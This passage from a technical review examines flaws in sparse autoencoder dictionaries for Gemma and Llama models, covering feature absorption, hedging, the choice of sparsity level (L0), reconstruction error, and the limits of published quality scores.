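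The missed cases may also be common ones. In the toy model, the saving from absorption is proportional to how often the child feature occurs, and a common child is more likely to have a latent of its own. If this also holds in real dictionaries, a latent for a dangerous topic could miss some of its best-known examples while detecting obscure ones.

A researcher who has found the absorbing latents can easily repair a detector. Latent 1085 fires on forms of "short", all of which start with S, so adding it to latent 6510 raises recall without false alarms. But finding all such latents requires labeled examples, which would be enough to train a linear probe instead. Martin-Linares and Ling consider discovering features without labels the clearest advantage of SAEs, but studies that work without labels can't make this repair.

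Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to detect absorption from the weights, without labels. In the toy model, the parent's latent has identical encoder and decoder directions when there is no absorption. With full absorption, its encoder is p − c and its decoder direction is p, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. A researcher could compute this similarity for every latent in a released file, but encoders and decoders can differ for other reasons, so a low value would only be a reason to look more closely.

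Absorption, like splitting, makes ablations incomplete. If a researcher sets latent 6510 to zero to remove "starts with S", the model can still use the S direction in latent 1085 to answer correctly for "short". The researcher might conclude that the model has a backup mechanism. Setting latent 1085 to zero as well would remove the S direction, but it would also remove other information about the word "short".

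Chanin and colleagues ran an editing experiment whose results are consistent with absorption. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and activated the latent for another letter. In the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect varied widely between words, with some edits working completely and others having no effect. Edits also worked better with 16K latents than with 65K. They didn't test whether the words whose edits failed were the absorbed ones, so other causes remain possible.

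Karvonen and colleagues found a similar effect of width on a more practical task. They trained a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so that it learned gender along with profession. They then zeroed the latents most closely tied to gender and checked whether the classifier became better at identifying professions in a balanced set. In Gemma Scope, this worked less well with wider dictionaries. They suggest that splitting or absorption is the reason, but their test can't distinguish between the two.

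Absorption can make one mechanism look like several in a circuit. For most S words, the circuit would show latent 6510 contributing to the answer "S". For "short", it would show latent 1085 instead, with no node for "starts with S". A full account of how the model spells would need an extra node for every absorbed word, and a researcher could conclude that the model has memorised the first letters of those words separately, even though it represents them along the same direction as the rest.

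## The sparsity level fixed at release

Both absorption and splitting get worse at low L0, so a study's results depend partly on how sparse its dictionary is. The people who train a dictionary set its L0 by choosing K, a sparsity penalty or a target L0. Later users can only choose among the released files, and many accept a default.

### How a study gets its L0

The sample code in *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, Google's model card for the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, loads a "canonical" file. For each layer and width, this is the file with average L0 closest to 100, and a list in the SAELens library records the choice. The term is unrelated to the canonical units that Leask and colleagues looked for.

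The rule gives uneven results because the available L0 values differ between layers. For layer 10 with 16K latents, Google offers files with L0 values of 21, 39, 77, 166 and 395, so the rule selects 77. For layer 2, the values on either side of 100 are 53 and 141, so it selects 141. A researcher who compares the canonical dictionaries of these two layers is therefore using a layer 2 dictionary almost twice as dense as the layer 10 one.

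Users who start from Neuronpedia's labels also inherit their L0. Neuronpedia's *12-GEMMASCOPE-RES-1M* shows a dictionary with an L0 of 107, although Google offers the same layer and width at 19, 26, 58 and 207. For layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's *0-GEMMASCOPE-RES-131K* shows one with an L0 of 41. A label for a latent in one file may not apply to the latent with the same number in another, so users who want the labels have a reason to keep the L0 that comes with them.

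For Gemma Scope 2, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* lists an L0 of 10 to 20 as small, 30 to 60 as medium, and 60 to 150 as large. It recommends medium but uses small in its sample code. It is unclear how many published studies state their L0. If a paper cites only the canonical file, readers have to look up the number.

### Feature hedging

L0 determines how much detail a dictionary captures, and a low L0 can also change what the latents represent. This happens through a form of hedging, in which latents mix correlated features, as they do in narrow dictionaries.

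Chanin and colleagues analysed a case with a single latent and two perpendicular features, A and B. A occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs and together with B in 10 percent, and B never occurs alone. The table compares a latent that points exactly along A with one that includes some of B.

| Latent's direction | Squared error, A alone | Squared error, A and B | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
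| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent reconstructs better on average, so training favours it even though it matches neither feature. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one.

Hedging can also occur when the features don't form a hierarchy. When B occurred more often with A than without it, a weak sparsity penalty produced hedging and a strong one prevented it. When B occurred less often with A than without it, the latent included a negative amount of B, which no sparsity penalty removed. When the features were independent, the latent learned A correctly, but the decoder's constant term included B at a strength of 0.2, equal to B's probability.

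Hedging and absorption both blur the boundary between related features, but they have different causes and leave different patterns in the weights. For a parent feature and its child:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction loss | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents | Only the parent has one | Both have one |
| Parent's encoder | Includes some of the child | Subtracts some of the child |
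| Parent's decoder direction | Includes some of the child | Unchanged |
| Dictionaries most affected | Narrow | Wide |

Chanin and colleagues also found hedging in a dictionary of 8,192 latents they had trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They added one latent and continued training, and the new latent came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. Steering with the original "rel" latent would therefore have added some of the stylesheet direction too.

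Since the two flaws push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, a trainer can try to balance them. In nested training, weighting the inner groups' losses more heavily increases hedging but reduces absorption. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over equal weights, though Chanin and colleagues don't expect any single setting to remove both problems. *Feature Hedging* inspired a later release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which lets the outer groups' losses adjust the inner latents because this moderates hedging in toy models.

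### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a dictionary can mix features even when it has enough latents, if too few of them can fire at once. Suppose B now has its own latent, but only one latent may fire on each input. When an input contains both features, the dictionary must represent them with one latent, so mixing them can again reduce the error. Absorption would reduce it further in this case, because B never occurs without A. If B's latent pointed along A + B, the dictionary would reconstruct every input exactly. Low L0 can therefore cause either flaw, depending on how the features occur together.

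The test used five artificial features, each present in 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The fifth feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution, but with its L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the first four features each took on part of the fifth. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative part of the fifth instead.

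Negative correlations are common in language, since most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter". A researcher who steered with this latent would also suppress Harry Potter, and probably wouldn't think to check for that.

A larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, compared SAEs trained at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE at 11 recovered the features. At 18 many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was affected. Even so, the SAE at 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary with the correct directions and the same L0 (4.88). The paper proves that whenever L0 is below its true value, small changes to the correct dictionary can lower its error, so better training would not solve the problem.

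Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off, in which a sparser dictionary reconstructs less accurately, and they prefer designs with less error at the same L0. This experiment is a strong objection to that practice, which would reject the correct dictionary in favour of one that mixes features. But the experiment depends on artificial data in which the number of active features is known. That number is unknown for language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a particular released file has too low an L0.

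How L0 changes during training also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to the correct value of 11, the SAE recovered the features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Llama Scope and both Gemma suites start dense and become sparser, so they approach their final L0 from above, which is safer but doesn't help if the final value is too low.

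### Looking for a suitable L0

Since mixed latents share components, their directions should overlap more than pure ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

c = 2 / (M(M − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Here M is the number of latents, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and the sum covers each pair once. In the toy case, a pure A latent and a pure B latent give c = 0. Replacing the pure A latent with one in the direction (0.96, 0.28) gives c = 0.28. With 50 artificial features, c was lowest at the true L0.

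For language models, they trained dictionaries at many L0 values. They compared this measure, and another based on how strongly activations project onto the latents' directions, with the scores of k-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks. The probes scored highest at an L0 of about 200 at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the suitable range was about 200 to 250.

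The measures are better at identifying L0 values that are clearly too low than at identifying one correct value. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the projection measure rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher values, and its minimum was in that flat range. Instead of the minimum, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the L0 at the bend just before the sharp rise, which matched the best probe scores. They present the measure as a guide and not a perfect test.

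They also found that most open SAEs with a listed L0 on both Neuronpedia and SAELens have an L0 below 100, and concluded that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. That conclusion goes beyond their tests, which covered a few layers of two small models. They see no reason why other layers should behave differently, but larger models may need different L0 values.

### What the first-letter tests show

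The first-letter experiments on Gemma Scope point to lower L0 values. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues took the latent whose encoder best matched a linear probe and measured its precision and recall. At low L0, these latents tended to have high precision and low recall, and the reverse was true at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Even at the best available L0, no dictionary matched the linear probe.

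Latents with the same F1 score can make different kinds of errors. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words that start with S. A latent in a sparse dictionary fires on 600 of them and on 20 other words. A latent in a dense dictionary fires on 900 and on 530 others. Both have an F1 of 0.74, but a study that used them to count S words would report 620 with the first and 1,430 with the second.

The two sets of results support different files. At layer 10 with 16K latents, the first-letter results favour the file with an L0 of 39, while extrapolating from the results for layers 5 and 12 in *Sparse but Wrong* favours the file with an L0 of 166. The canonical file has an L0 of 77, which matches neither.

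| Evidence or release | L0 |
|---|---|
| First letters, Gemma 2 2B, layers 0–12 | 25–50 |
| First letters, Gemma 2 2B, layers 13–25 | 50–100 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | About 200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 200–250 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | About 200 |
| Gemma Scope, canonical files | Closest available to 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 10 or 100 at all layers; 10, 50 or 150 at four |
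| Llama Scope | 50 |

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. If the first-letter test counts every firing as a detection, weak firings on the wrong words lower a dense dictionary's score, whereas a trained probe can learn to ignore them. The *Sparse but Wrong* probes also covered many more concepts and could combine up to 16 latents. The dictionaries differed too, since Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and most of those in *Sparse but Wrong* used BatchTopK.

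There may be no single best L0. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring one from the first-letter averages, because the results also vary between letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 at layer 12 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did much better than BatchTopK at high L0 in their probing tests.

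Even the densest Gemma Scope 2 files would be somewhat too sparse by the *Sparse but Wrong* estimates, and Llama Scope would be much too sparse. But those estimates are for other models, and an L0 of 50 looks reasonable by the first-letter results. The files with a target L0 of 10 are below both ranges, so the evidence against them is stronger, although nobody seems to have run either test on Gemma 3.

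### Evidence that L0 matters less

Some evidence suggests that the choice of L0 may have only a small effect in practice. When McDougall and colleagues compared Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the 1B model, a higher L0 improved reconstruction but had little effect on how well a language model could describe the latents. If low L0 badly corrupted latents, their descriptions would probably score worse at low L0. But a latent for French poetry with a small negative "Harry Potter" component would still fire mostly on French poetry, so its description could score well. The result is therefore better evidence against obvious mixing than against the subtle mixing that affects steering.

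*Feature Hedging* reports that very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, but the effect was minor compared with that of width. However, the hedging test could miss mixing caused by a low L0, because it only adds latents and doesn't increase the number that may fire on a token.

David Chanin is the first author of the three papers that provide most of the evidence about L0 here. Their code is public, and a test by another group on the released Gemma Scope files would be especially useful, since *Sparse but Wrong* relies on newly trained dictionaries.

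### How L0 affects later studies

A wrong L0 can lead a researcher to mistake a flaw in the dictionary for a flaw in the language model. Someone who loads the layer 10 file with an L0 of 21 might find a latent that detects only some legal texts, and conclude that the model has no general concept of law. The file with an L0 of 166 might have a latent that detects more of them, though with more false alarms. Testing the first latent on more legal texts would give a more precise estimate of how often it misses them, but would not make it miss fewer.

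Comparisons between layers can go wrong in the same way. If a concept's latent has higher recall but lower precision in the canonical file for layer 2 than in the one for layer 10, the difference in L0 could be the cause. To study how a concept develops through the model, researchers should choose files with similar L0 values, even if some are not canonical.

By the swap test, these are recipe flaws, and Gemma Scope users can easily check whether a result depends on the dictionary by repeating the analysis on files with the same layer and width but different L0. If the result changes, it does depend on the dictionary, but an unchanged result is weaker evidence that the result is about the model, since the files reportedly share a random seed. Computing c for each file could also help. It needs no text or labels, and a single graphics processor can quickly compare the roughly 134 million pairs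 of latents in a 16K dictionary.

The other suites offer fewer sparsity levels, which makes this check harder. Llama Scope has only one, so its users would have to train a new dictionary to find out whether K = 50 explains a result.

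## Reconstruction error and unfamiliar text

Even at a suitable L0, an SAE does not reproduce activations exactly. The error term is the activation minus its reconstruction:

e = x − x̂

In the toy TopK dictionary, the activation (3, 5) has the reconstruction (3.48, 4.64), so its error term is (−0.48, 0.36). Released dictionaries can have large error terms. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fitted a curve to the Gemma Scope dictionaries with L0 near 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The curve gives an FVU of about 0.31 for a dictionary with 16K latents, so nearly a third of the variance lies outside the reconstruction. A researcher who studies only the latents would miss that variance.

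### Comparing published figures

Llama Scope's printed formula divides the error by total squared length instead of variance, which can change the result a lot. Suppose the mean activation accounts for 80 percent of the total squared length and the error for 5 percent. The Llama Scope formula gives 95 percent explained. But the variance is only the remaining 20 percent of the squared length, so the FVU is 5/20, and the explained share is 75 percent. If m is the mean's share of the squared length and r is the error's share, then

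FVU = r / (1 − m)

A reader can therefore convert one figure into the other after measuring m on a sample of activations.

Papers that subtract the mean can still differ in how they average. Suppose every token has a squared error of 1, half the tokens have a squared distance of 2 from the mean, and the other half have a squared distance of 18. Dividing the average error by the average distance gives an FVU of 0.10, while dividing for each token and then averaging the ratios gives 0.28. SAEBench has changed its formula for explained variance, and Gupte and colleagues list the earlier formula as "incorrect".

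Delta LM loss does not require these choices. With Llama Scope's wider dictionary at layer 15, the loss rises by 0.162. If the loss is in natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability that the model gives the correct next token falls by about 15 percent.

Some papers convert this loss into a score, where 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as removing the activation. Removing the residual stream ruins the model, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. Gupte and colleagues gave a Gemma Scope dictionary a score of 0.988 on their compressed copy of Gemma 2 2B, even though the loss rose from 3.125 to 3.234, which raised perplexity by about 12 percent.

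The evaluation text matters too. He and colleagues used 50 million tokens of text similar to Llama Scope's training data, while Lieberum and colleagues used about 2 million tokens similar to Gemma Scope's. The two groups also disagree about which site is easiest to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues found the highest delta LM loss on the residual stream, but He and colleagues report that their residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than the others on both delta LM loss and explained variance. The unusual variance formula can't explain the disagreement about loss.

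Explained variance may also mislead comparisons between language models of different sizes. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one person's research log, reports that at fixed sparsity, explained variance can rise with model size because the activations' variance grows, even while the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions less well. This is weak evidence, since the log covers one common setting and does not claim a general scaling law, but it is a reason to report delta LM loss as well.

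### Whether the error is harmless noise

A large reconstruction error would matter less if it had little effect on the language model's output. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each token, he compared the effect of replacing the activation with its reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with a random point equally far from the activation.

He measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. KL divergence detects changes that the prediction loss misses. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 and two wrong words 0.4 and 0.1. If the substitution swaps the probabilities of the two wrong words, the loss for that word stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

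Depending on the layer, the SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. The gap remained when Gurnee made the substitution at only one token, so errors accumulating across the text did not cause it. It also remained when he allowed for the reconstructions being too short. For SAEs on attention output, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

In reply, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) argued that a random direction is the wrong comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector does not reflect this. If a model were sensitive to only 50 of 1,000 perpendicular directions, a random vector would have on average 5 percent of its squared length in those 50. An SAE's error is the difference between a real activation and its reconstruction, so more of it may lie in directions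 the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore tried two other directions. One was the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text, and the other was the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They confirmed Gurnee's gap for random directions, but most of it disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, the SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the artificial differences. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears with a better baseline, but Lee and Heimersheim report that it varies considerably between layers.

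The reply is a good answer to the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it does not show that they are harmless, because a step toward a mixture of real activations also changes the predictions. Lee and Heimersheim also found that the errors of sparser dictionaries had more effect, even at equal length. A low L0 can therefore make the error larger and make an error of any given size more disruptive.

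Another experiment suggests that sums of latents lack a property of real activations. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the model's predictions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from latents, matching some of the statistics and geometry of real combinations. These resembled real activations more closely than simpler mixtures did, but they had no such plateaus. However, the plateaus may depend on how latents combine rather than on the error term.

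### How much of the error is predictable

If an SAE had no latent for a direction u of length 1, and its other latents were perpendicular to u, its error on every token would be (u·x)u, which is a linear function of the activation x. A threshold produces an error that no linear function fits exactly. For example, if a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2, the error along its direction is 1.5 when the raw strength is 1.5, but zero when the raw strength is 2.5.

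Engels and colleagues measured how much of the reconstruction error in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope can be predicted linearly from the activations. They collected about 247,000 activations from the Pile, a public text collection, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest. Across widths, sparsity levels, layers and models, the maps predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length, and 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector itself.

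Next they added the predicted error to the reconstruction and measured what remained, which they call nonlinear error. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with L0 near 60, it stayed at about 0.122 of the activations' variance as width grew, while the total FVU followed the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

where W is the width. The curve gives these values:

| Width | Total FVU | Nonlinear error | Remainder |
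|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.311 | 0.122 | 0.189 |
| 131K | 0.251 | 0.122 | 0.129 |
| 1M | 0.219 | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Unlimited | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.064 |

The last row assumes that the trend continues well beyond the widths tested. If it does, even an arbitrarily wide dictionary of this kind would leave almost a fifth of the variance unexplained. The nonlinear error may be a method flaw because it persists as width changes, but it falls when L0 rises, so the recipe affects it too. At other layers it also fell somewhat as width increased.

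Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one 16K dictionary's error to find out whether the two parts differ in kind. The SAE for the linear part reached an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on a test of their descriptions. They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts that a larger SAE could learn. The differences are modest, though, and both new SAEs left more than half the variance unexplained.

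Both parts increased the language model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so both matter. The nonlinear part is also hard to remove. Engels and colleagues kept the released decoder directions but replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for better strengths for them. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a poor encoder is probably not its main cause.

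Wide and narrow dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. Switching to a wider Gemma Scope file should reduce the average error, but the passages that the narrower file reconstructed worst will probably still be among the worst.

### End-to-end finetuning

Ordinary SAE training penalises the length of the error without considering its effect on the language model. End-to-end training also runs the model on the reconstruction and penalises changes in its predictions. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues did this briefly for "a select few" SAEs after ordinary training. The loss was

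L = (MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β)

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error, KL is the change in predictions, and β sets their relative weight. The factor α is MSE divided by KL (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), and training treats it as fixed when it computes gradients. As a result, a 1 percent cut in KL counts as much as a β percent cut in the squared error, whatever units the two are in.

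The evaluation section of the Gemma Scope 2 report gives no separate results for these SAEs. The closest evidence comes from Lee and Heimersheim, who examined GPT-2 SAEs that other researchers had trained end to end from the start. The GPT-2 SAEs had larger errors than ordinary SAEs, but those errors damaged the model's predictions less. However, pushing an activation along a latent's direction changed the output no more than it did for ordinary SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end training spreads latents more evenly across the space, including into directions that the model uses little. They also warn that comparing the designs at equal L0 may be unfair.

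A low delta LM loss doesn't show that a dictionary has learned the model's own features, because it may have learned another combination of directions that leads to similar predictions. Gemma Scope 2's finetuning keeps the reconstruction term, which should limit this problem, but any comparison between a finetuned dictionary and an ordinary one should still account for their different training methods.

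### Dropping or keeping the error term

Researchers who edit latents have to decide what to do with the error. They can run the model on the edited reconstruction alone, which drops the error, or add the original error back. The toy dictionary shows the difference for the activation (3, 5), where only latent C fires:

| Edit | Activation with the error dropped | Activation with the error kept |
|---|---|---|
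| None | (3.48, 4.64) | (3, 5) |
| C set to zero | (0, 0) | (−0.48, 0.36) |

Dropping the error term changes the model before the researcher edits anything. With Llama Scope's wider dictionary at layer 15, this raises the loss by 0.162. If setting a latent to zero then raises the loss by another 0.05, the researcher has measured that effect in a model already degraded by a larger amount. A behaviour that depends on information in the error term may disappear when the term is dropped, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that no latent matters for it.

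Keeping the error avoids this because the unedited model behaves normally. Chanin and colleagues kept it when they tested which latents help Gemma 2 spell "short". But part of a concept may remain in the error and survive the edit. If French text adds 10 units along some direction and the French latent supplies only 7 of them, setting that latent to zero leaves the other 3.

In a circuit, the error terms become extra nodes with no labels. Engels and colleagues note that circuit analysis relies on large error terms, which make circuits harder to interpret. If 40 percent of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the labeled latents account for at most 60 percent of it. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10 percent of the total error at one site from the SAEs of earlier components, so most of the influence through error nodes would remain unexplained. A circuit study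 should report the share of influence that passes through error nodes, since a diagram showing only labeled nodes can look complete.

Researchers who keep the error also assume that an edit does not change the error at later layers. Suppose a researcher edits a latent at layer 5 and adds back the error they recorded at layer 10 before the edit. The edit changes the activation at layer 10, which would normally change the error there too. The recorded error stays fixed, so the experiment can miss effects that pass through the error.

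Studies that only count latents or feed them to a classifier drop the error term by default. A linear probe on the raw activations is a useful check because it can use both the reconstruction and the error.

### Text unlike the training text

Neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope was trained on the special tokens at the start and end of a document. For the SAEs they trained on the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues also left out the tokens that open the user's turn, because their activations have much larger norms than others. One such token can distort an average. If 199 tokens each have a squared error of 1 and the first token has a squared error of 400, the average is about 3. Users should exclude these tokens when they compare their own measurements with published ones.

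Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position. In Gemma Scope's 131K dictionaries at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, error was close to zero for the first token after the special tokens and rose quickly over the next few. On the residual stream it kept rising before it levelled off, while on the MLP output it peaked at around the tenth token. Researchers who study short prompts may therefore see less error than the published average. If they compare short prompts with long ones, they may mistake the difference in error for a change in the language model.

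Llama Scope's training documents had at most 1,024 tokens. He et al. tested longer inputs on 166 documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. This number can vary with the text because He et al. replaced the strict TopK rule after training with a threshold that lets 50 latents fire on average. The long documents also came from a different collection, so part of the increase may come from their content. The degradation had levelled off by 8,192 tokens, which is reassuring, but Llama-3.1 accepts much longer inputs.

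Language also seems to matter. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta LM loss on several parts of the Pile, using the 65K dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and the 131K ones for Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. This is probably because the training text was mostly English. But the parts of the Pile also differ in subject and style. Testing the dictionaries on translations of the same passages would separate the effect of language from these differences.

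These are recipe flaws, because SAEs trained on other text might not have them. They can affect comparisons even when the average error looks acceptable. If a dictionary reconstructs English better than Finnish, a researcher may find more concept-specific latents for English and conclude that the language model represents English in more detail. Reporting FVU and delta LM loss separately for each language would reveal the difference in error but would not correct the conclusion.

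### Chat models and compressed models

Most Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries come from base models, while many users study the chat-tuned versions. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs for base models usually work on chat models too, and both release papers support this. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then compared base-model and chat-model dictionaries on them. The base dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as the chat ones, but their FVU was worse. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

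Llama Scope (He et al.) tested 64 residual-stream dictionaries on the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using 4,000 real conversations. Only the two at the last layer became clearly worse. At layer 15, the loss rose by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. The paper warns that the smaller increase doesn't mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, since predictions on chat text may be more robust to errors.

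The Gemma Scope comparison is more informative about the model than about the text, because its chat dictionaries were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat format, not on conversations. If conversations contain concepts that are rare in those documents, both kinds of dictionary could lack latents for them and still perform alike. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues instead used real user prompts with responses from the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind also tested chat-trained SAEs on detecting harmful intent.

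In a second post, on dataset dependence, Kissane and colleagues studied the refusal direction, a direction in a small Qwen chat model that is linked to declining harmful requests. SAEs trained on chat data represented it with fewer and more interpretable latents than SAEs trained on general web text. The result concerns only one direction in one small model. It is consistent with good average transfer, because a dictionary can reconstruct most chat activations well and still represent a concept specific to chat poorly.

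Compressed models raise the same issue, since a user may run a smaller version of the model that the SAE's trainers used. For their copy of Gemma 2 2B with many of its weights removed, Gupte and colleagues also compared the reconstructions of the released and newly trained residual-stream dictionaries at layer 12:

| Measure | Gemma Scope dictionary | Newly trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.883 |
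| Squared error | 1.680 | 1.492 |
| KL divergence | 0.114 | 0.219 |
| Delta LM loss | 0.109 | 0.172 |

The new dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately than the old one but damages predictions more, so a user's choice between them would depend on whether they looked only at explained variance or only at loss. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary, and the loss figures for this site support that conclusion.

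However, the comparison is flawed because the dictionaries differ in their training text as well as in the model. Gupte and colleagues trained the new dictionary on the Pile and say Gemma Scope was trained on it too, but Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope on text like Gemma 1's pretraining data. Some of the other evidence for transfer comes from two benchmark scores that Chanin advises against using in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Gupte and colleagues also studied only the removal of weights. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, could affect a dictionary differently.

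### Poor reconstruction and missing latents

Reconstruction error doesn't show whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular concept. A dictionary might reconstruct Finnish text badly and still have a latent that detects Finnish reliably. It might also have a small average error but no latent for a rare concept. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 2 percent of the variance on those tokens. If all tokens have similar variance, leaving the concept out entirely raises the overall FVU by only 0.00002.

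Measuring the reconstruction error on the relevant passages, as Leask and colleagues did for "make sure" in GPT-2, is more informative. But passages about a concept can be hard to reconstruct for other reasons, such as their language or length, so the researcher also needs similar passages without the concept for comparison.

A researcher who has labels for a concept can train the same kind of linear probe on the activation, the reconstruction and the error. If the probes work on the activation and the reconstruction but no single latent detects the concept, it is probably spread across several latents, as in splitting or absorption. If they work on the activation and the error but much less well on the reconstruction, the dictionary has mostly left the concept out.

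The probes' accuracies matter more than whether they beat chance. A probe for French poetry could do fairly well on the reconstruction by detecting French, even if the dictionary has no features for poetry, so French prose is a better contrast than English prose.

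## What published quality scores miss

Training probes on the error term takes labels and time, so many people who download a dictionary rely on the scores published with it. McDougall and colleagues warn in their Gemma Scope 2 report that there is no consensus on how to reliably measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. Each common metric tests only part of what an SAE does, and a dictionary with serious flaws can score well on most of them.

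### Sparsity and reconstruction

Comparing SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0 can favour absorption. In the toy model of a parent and a child feature, absorption lowered L0 while reconstruction stayed exact. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an SAE of unlimited width reconstructs every activation perfectly at an L0 of 1. It could do this by using a separate latent for each activation, but a researcher would learn nothing about the model from those latents.

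In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct well also find the right features. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. In a version where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

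In the other version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

These features were unusually crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while the highest similarity among 131,000 random directions in a space the size of Llama-3.1-8B's was also about 0.1. The recovery rates may therefore not apply to the public suites. But TopK succeeded in the first version, so crowding alone did not make recovery impossible. The 16K Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B also explain only about 69 percent of the variance, and the experiment shows that a dictionary can explain about that much and still miss most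 features.

Reconstruction scores can't reveal a flaw in a released file either. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to have converged even though the latents of autoencoders trained from different seeds are barely more similar than random directions.

### Scoring the descriptions of latents

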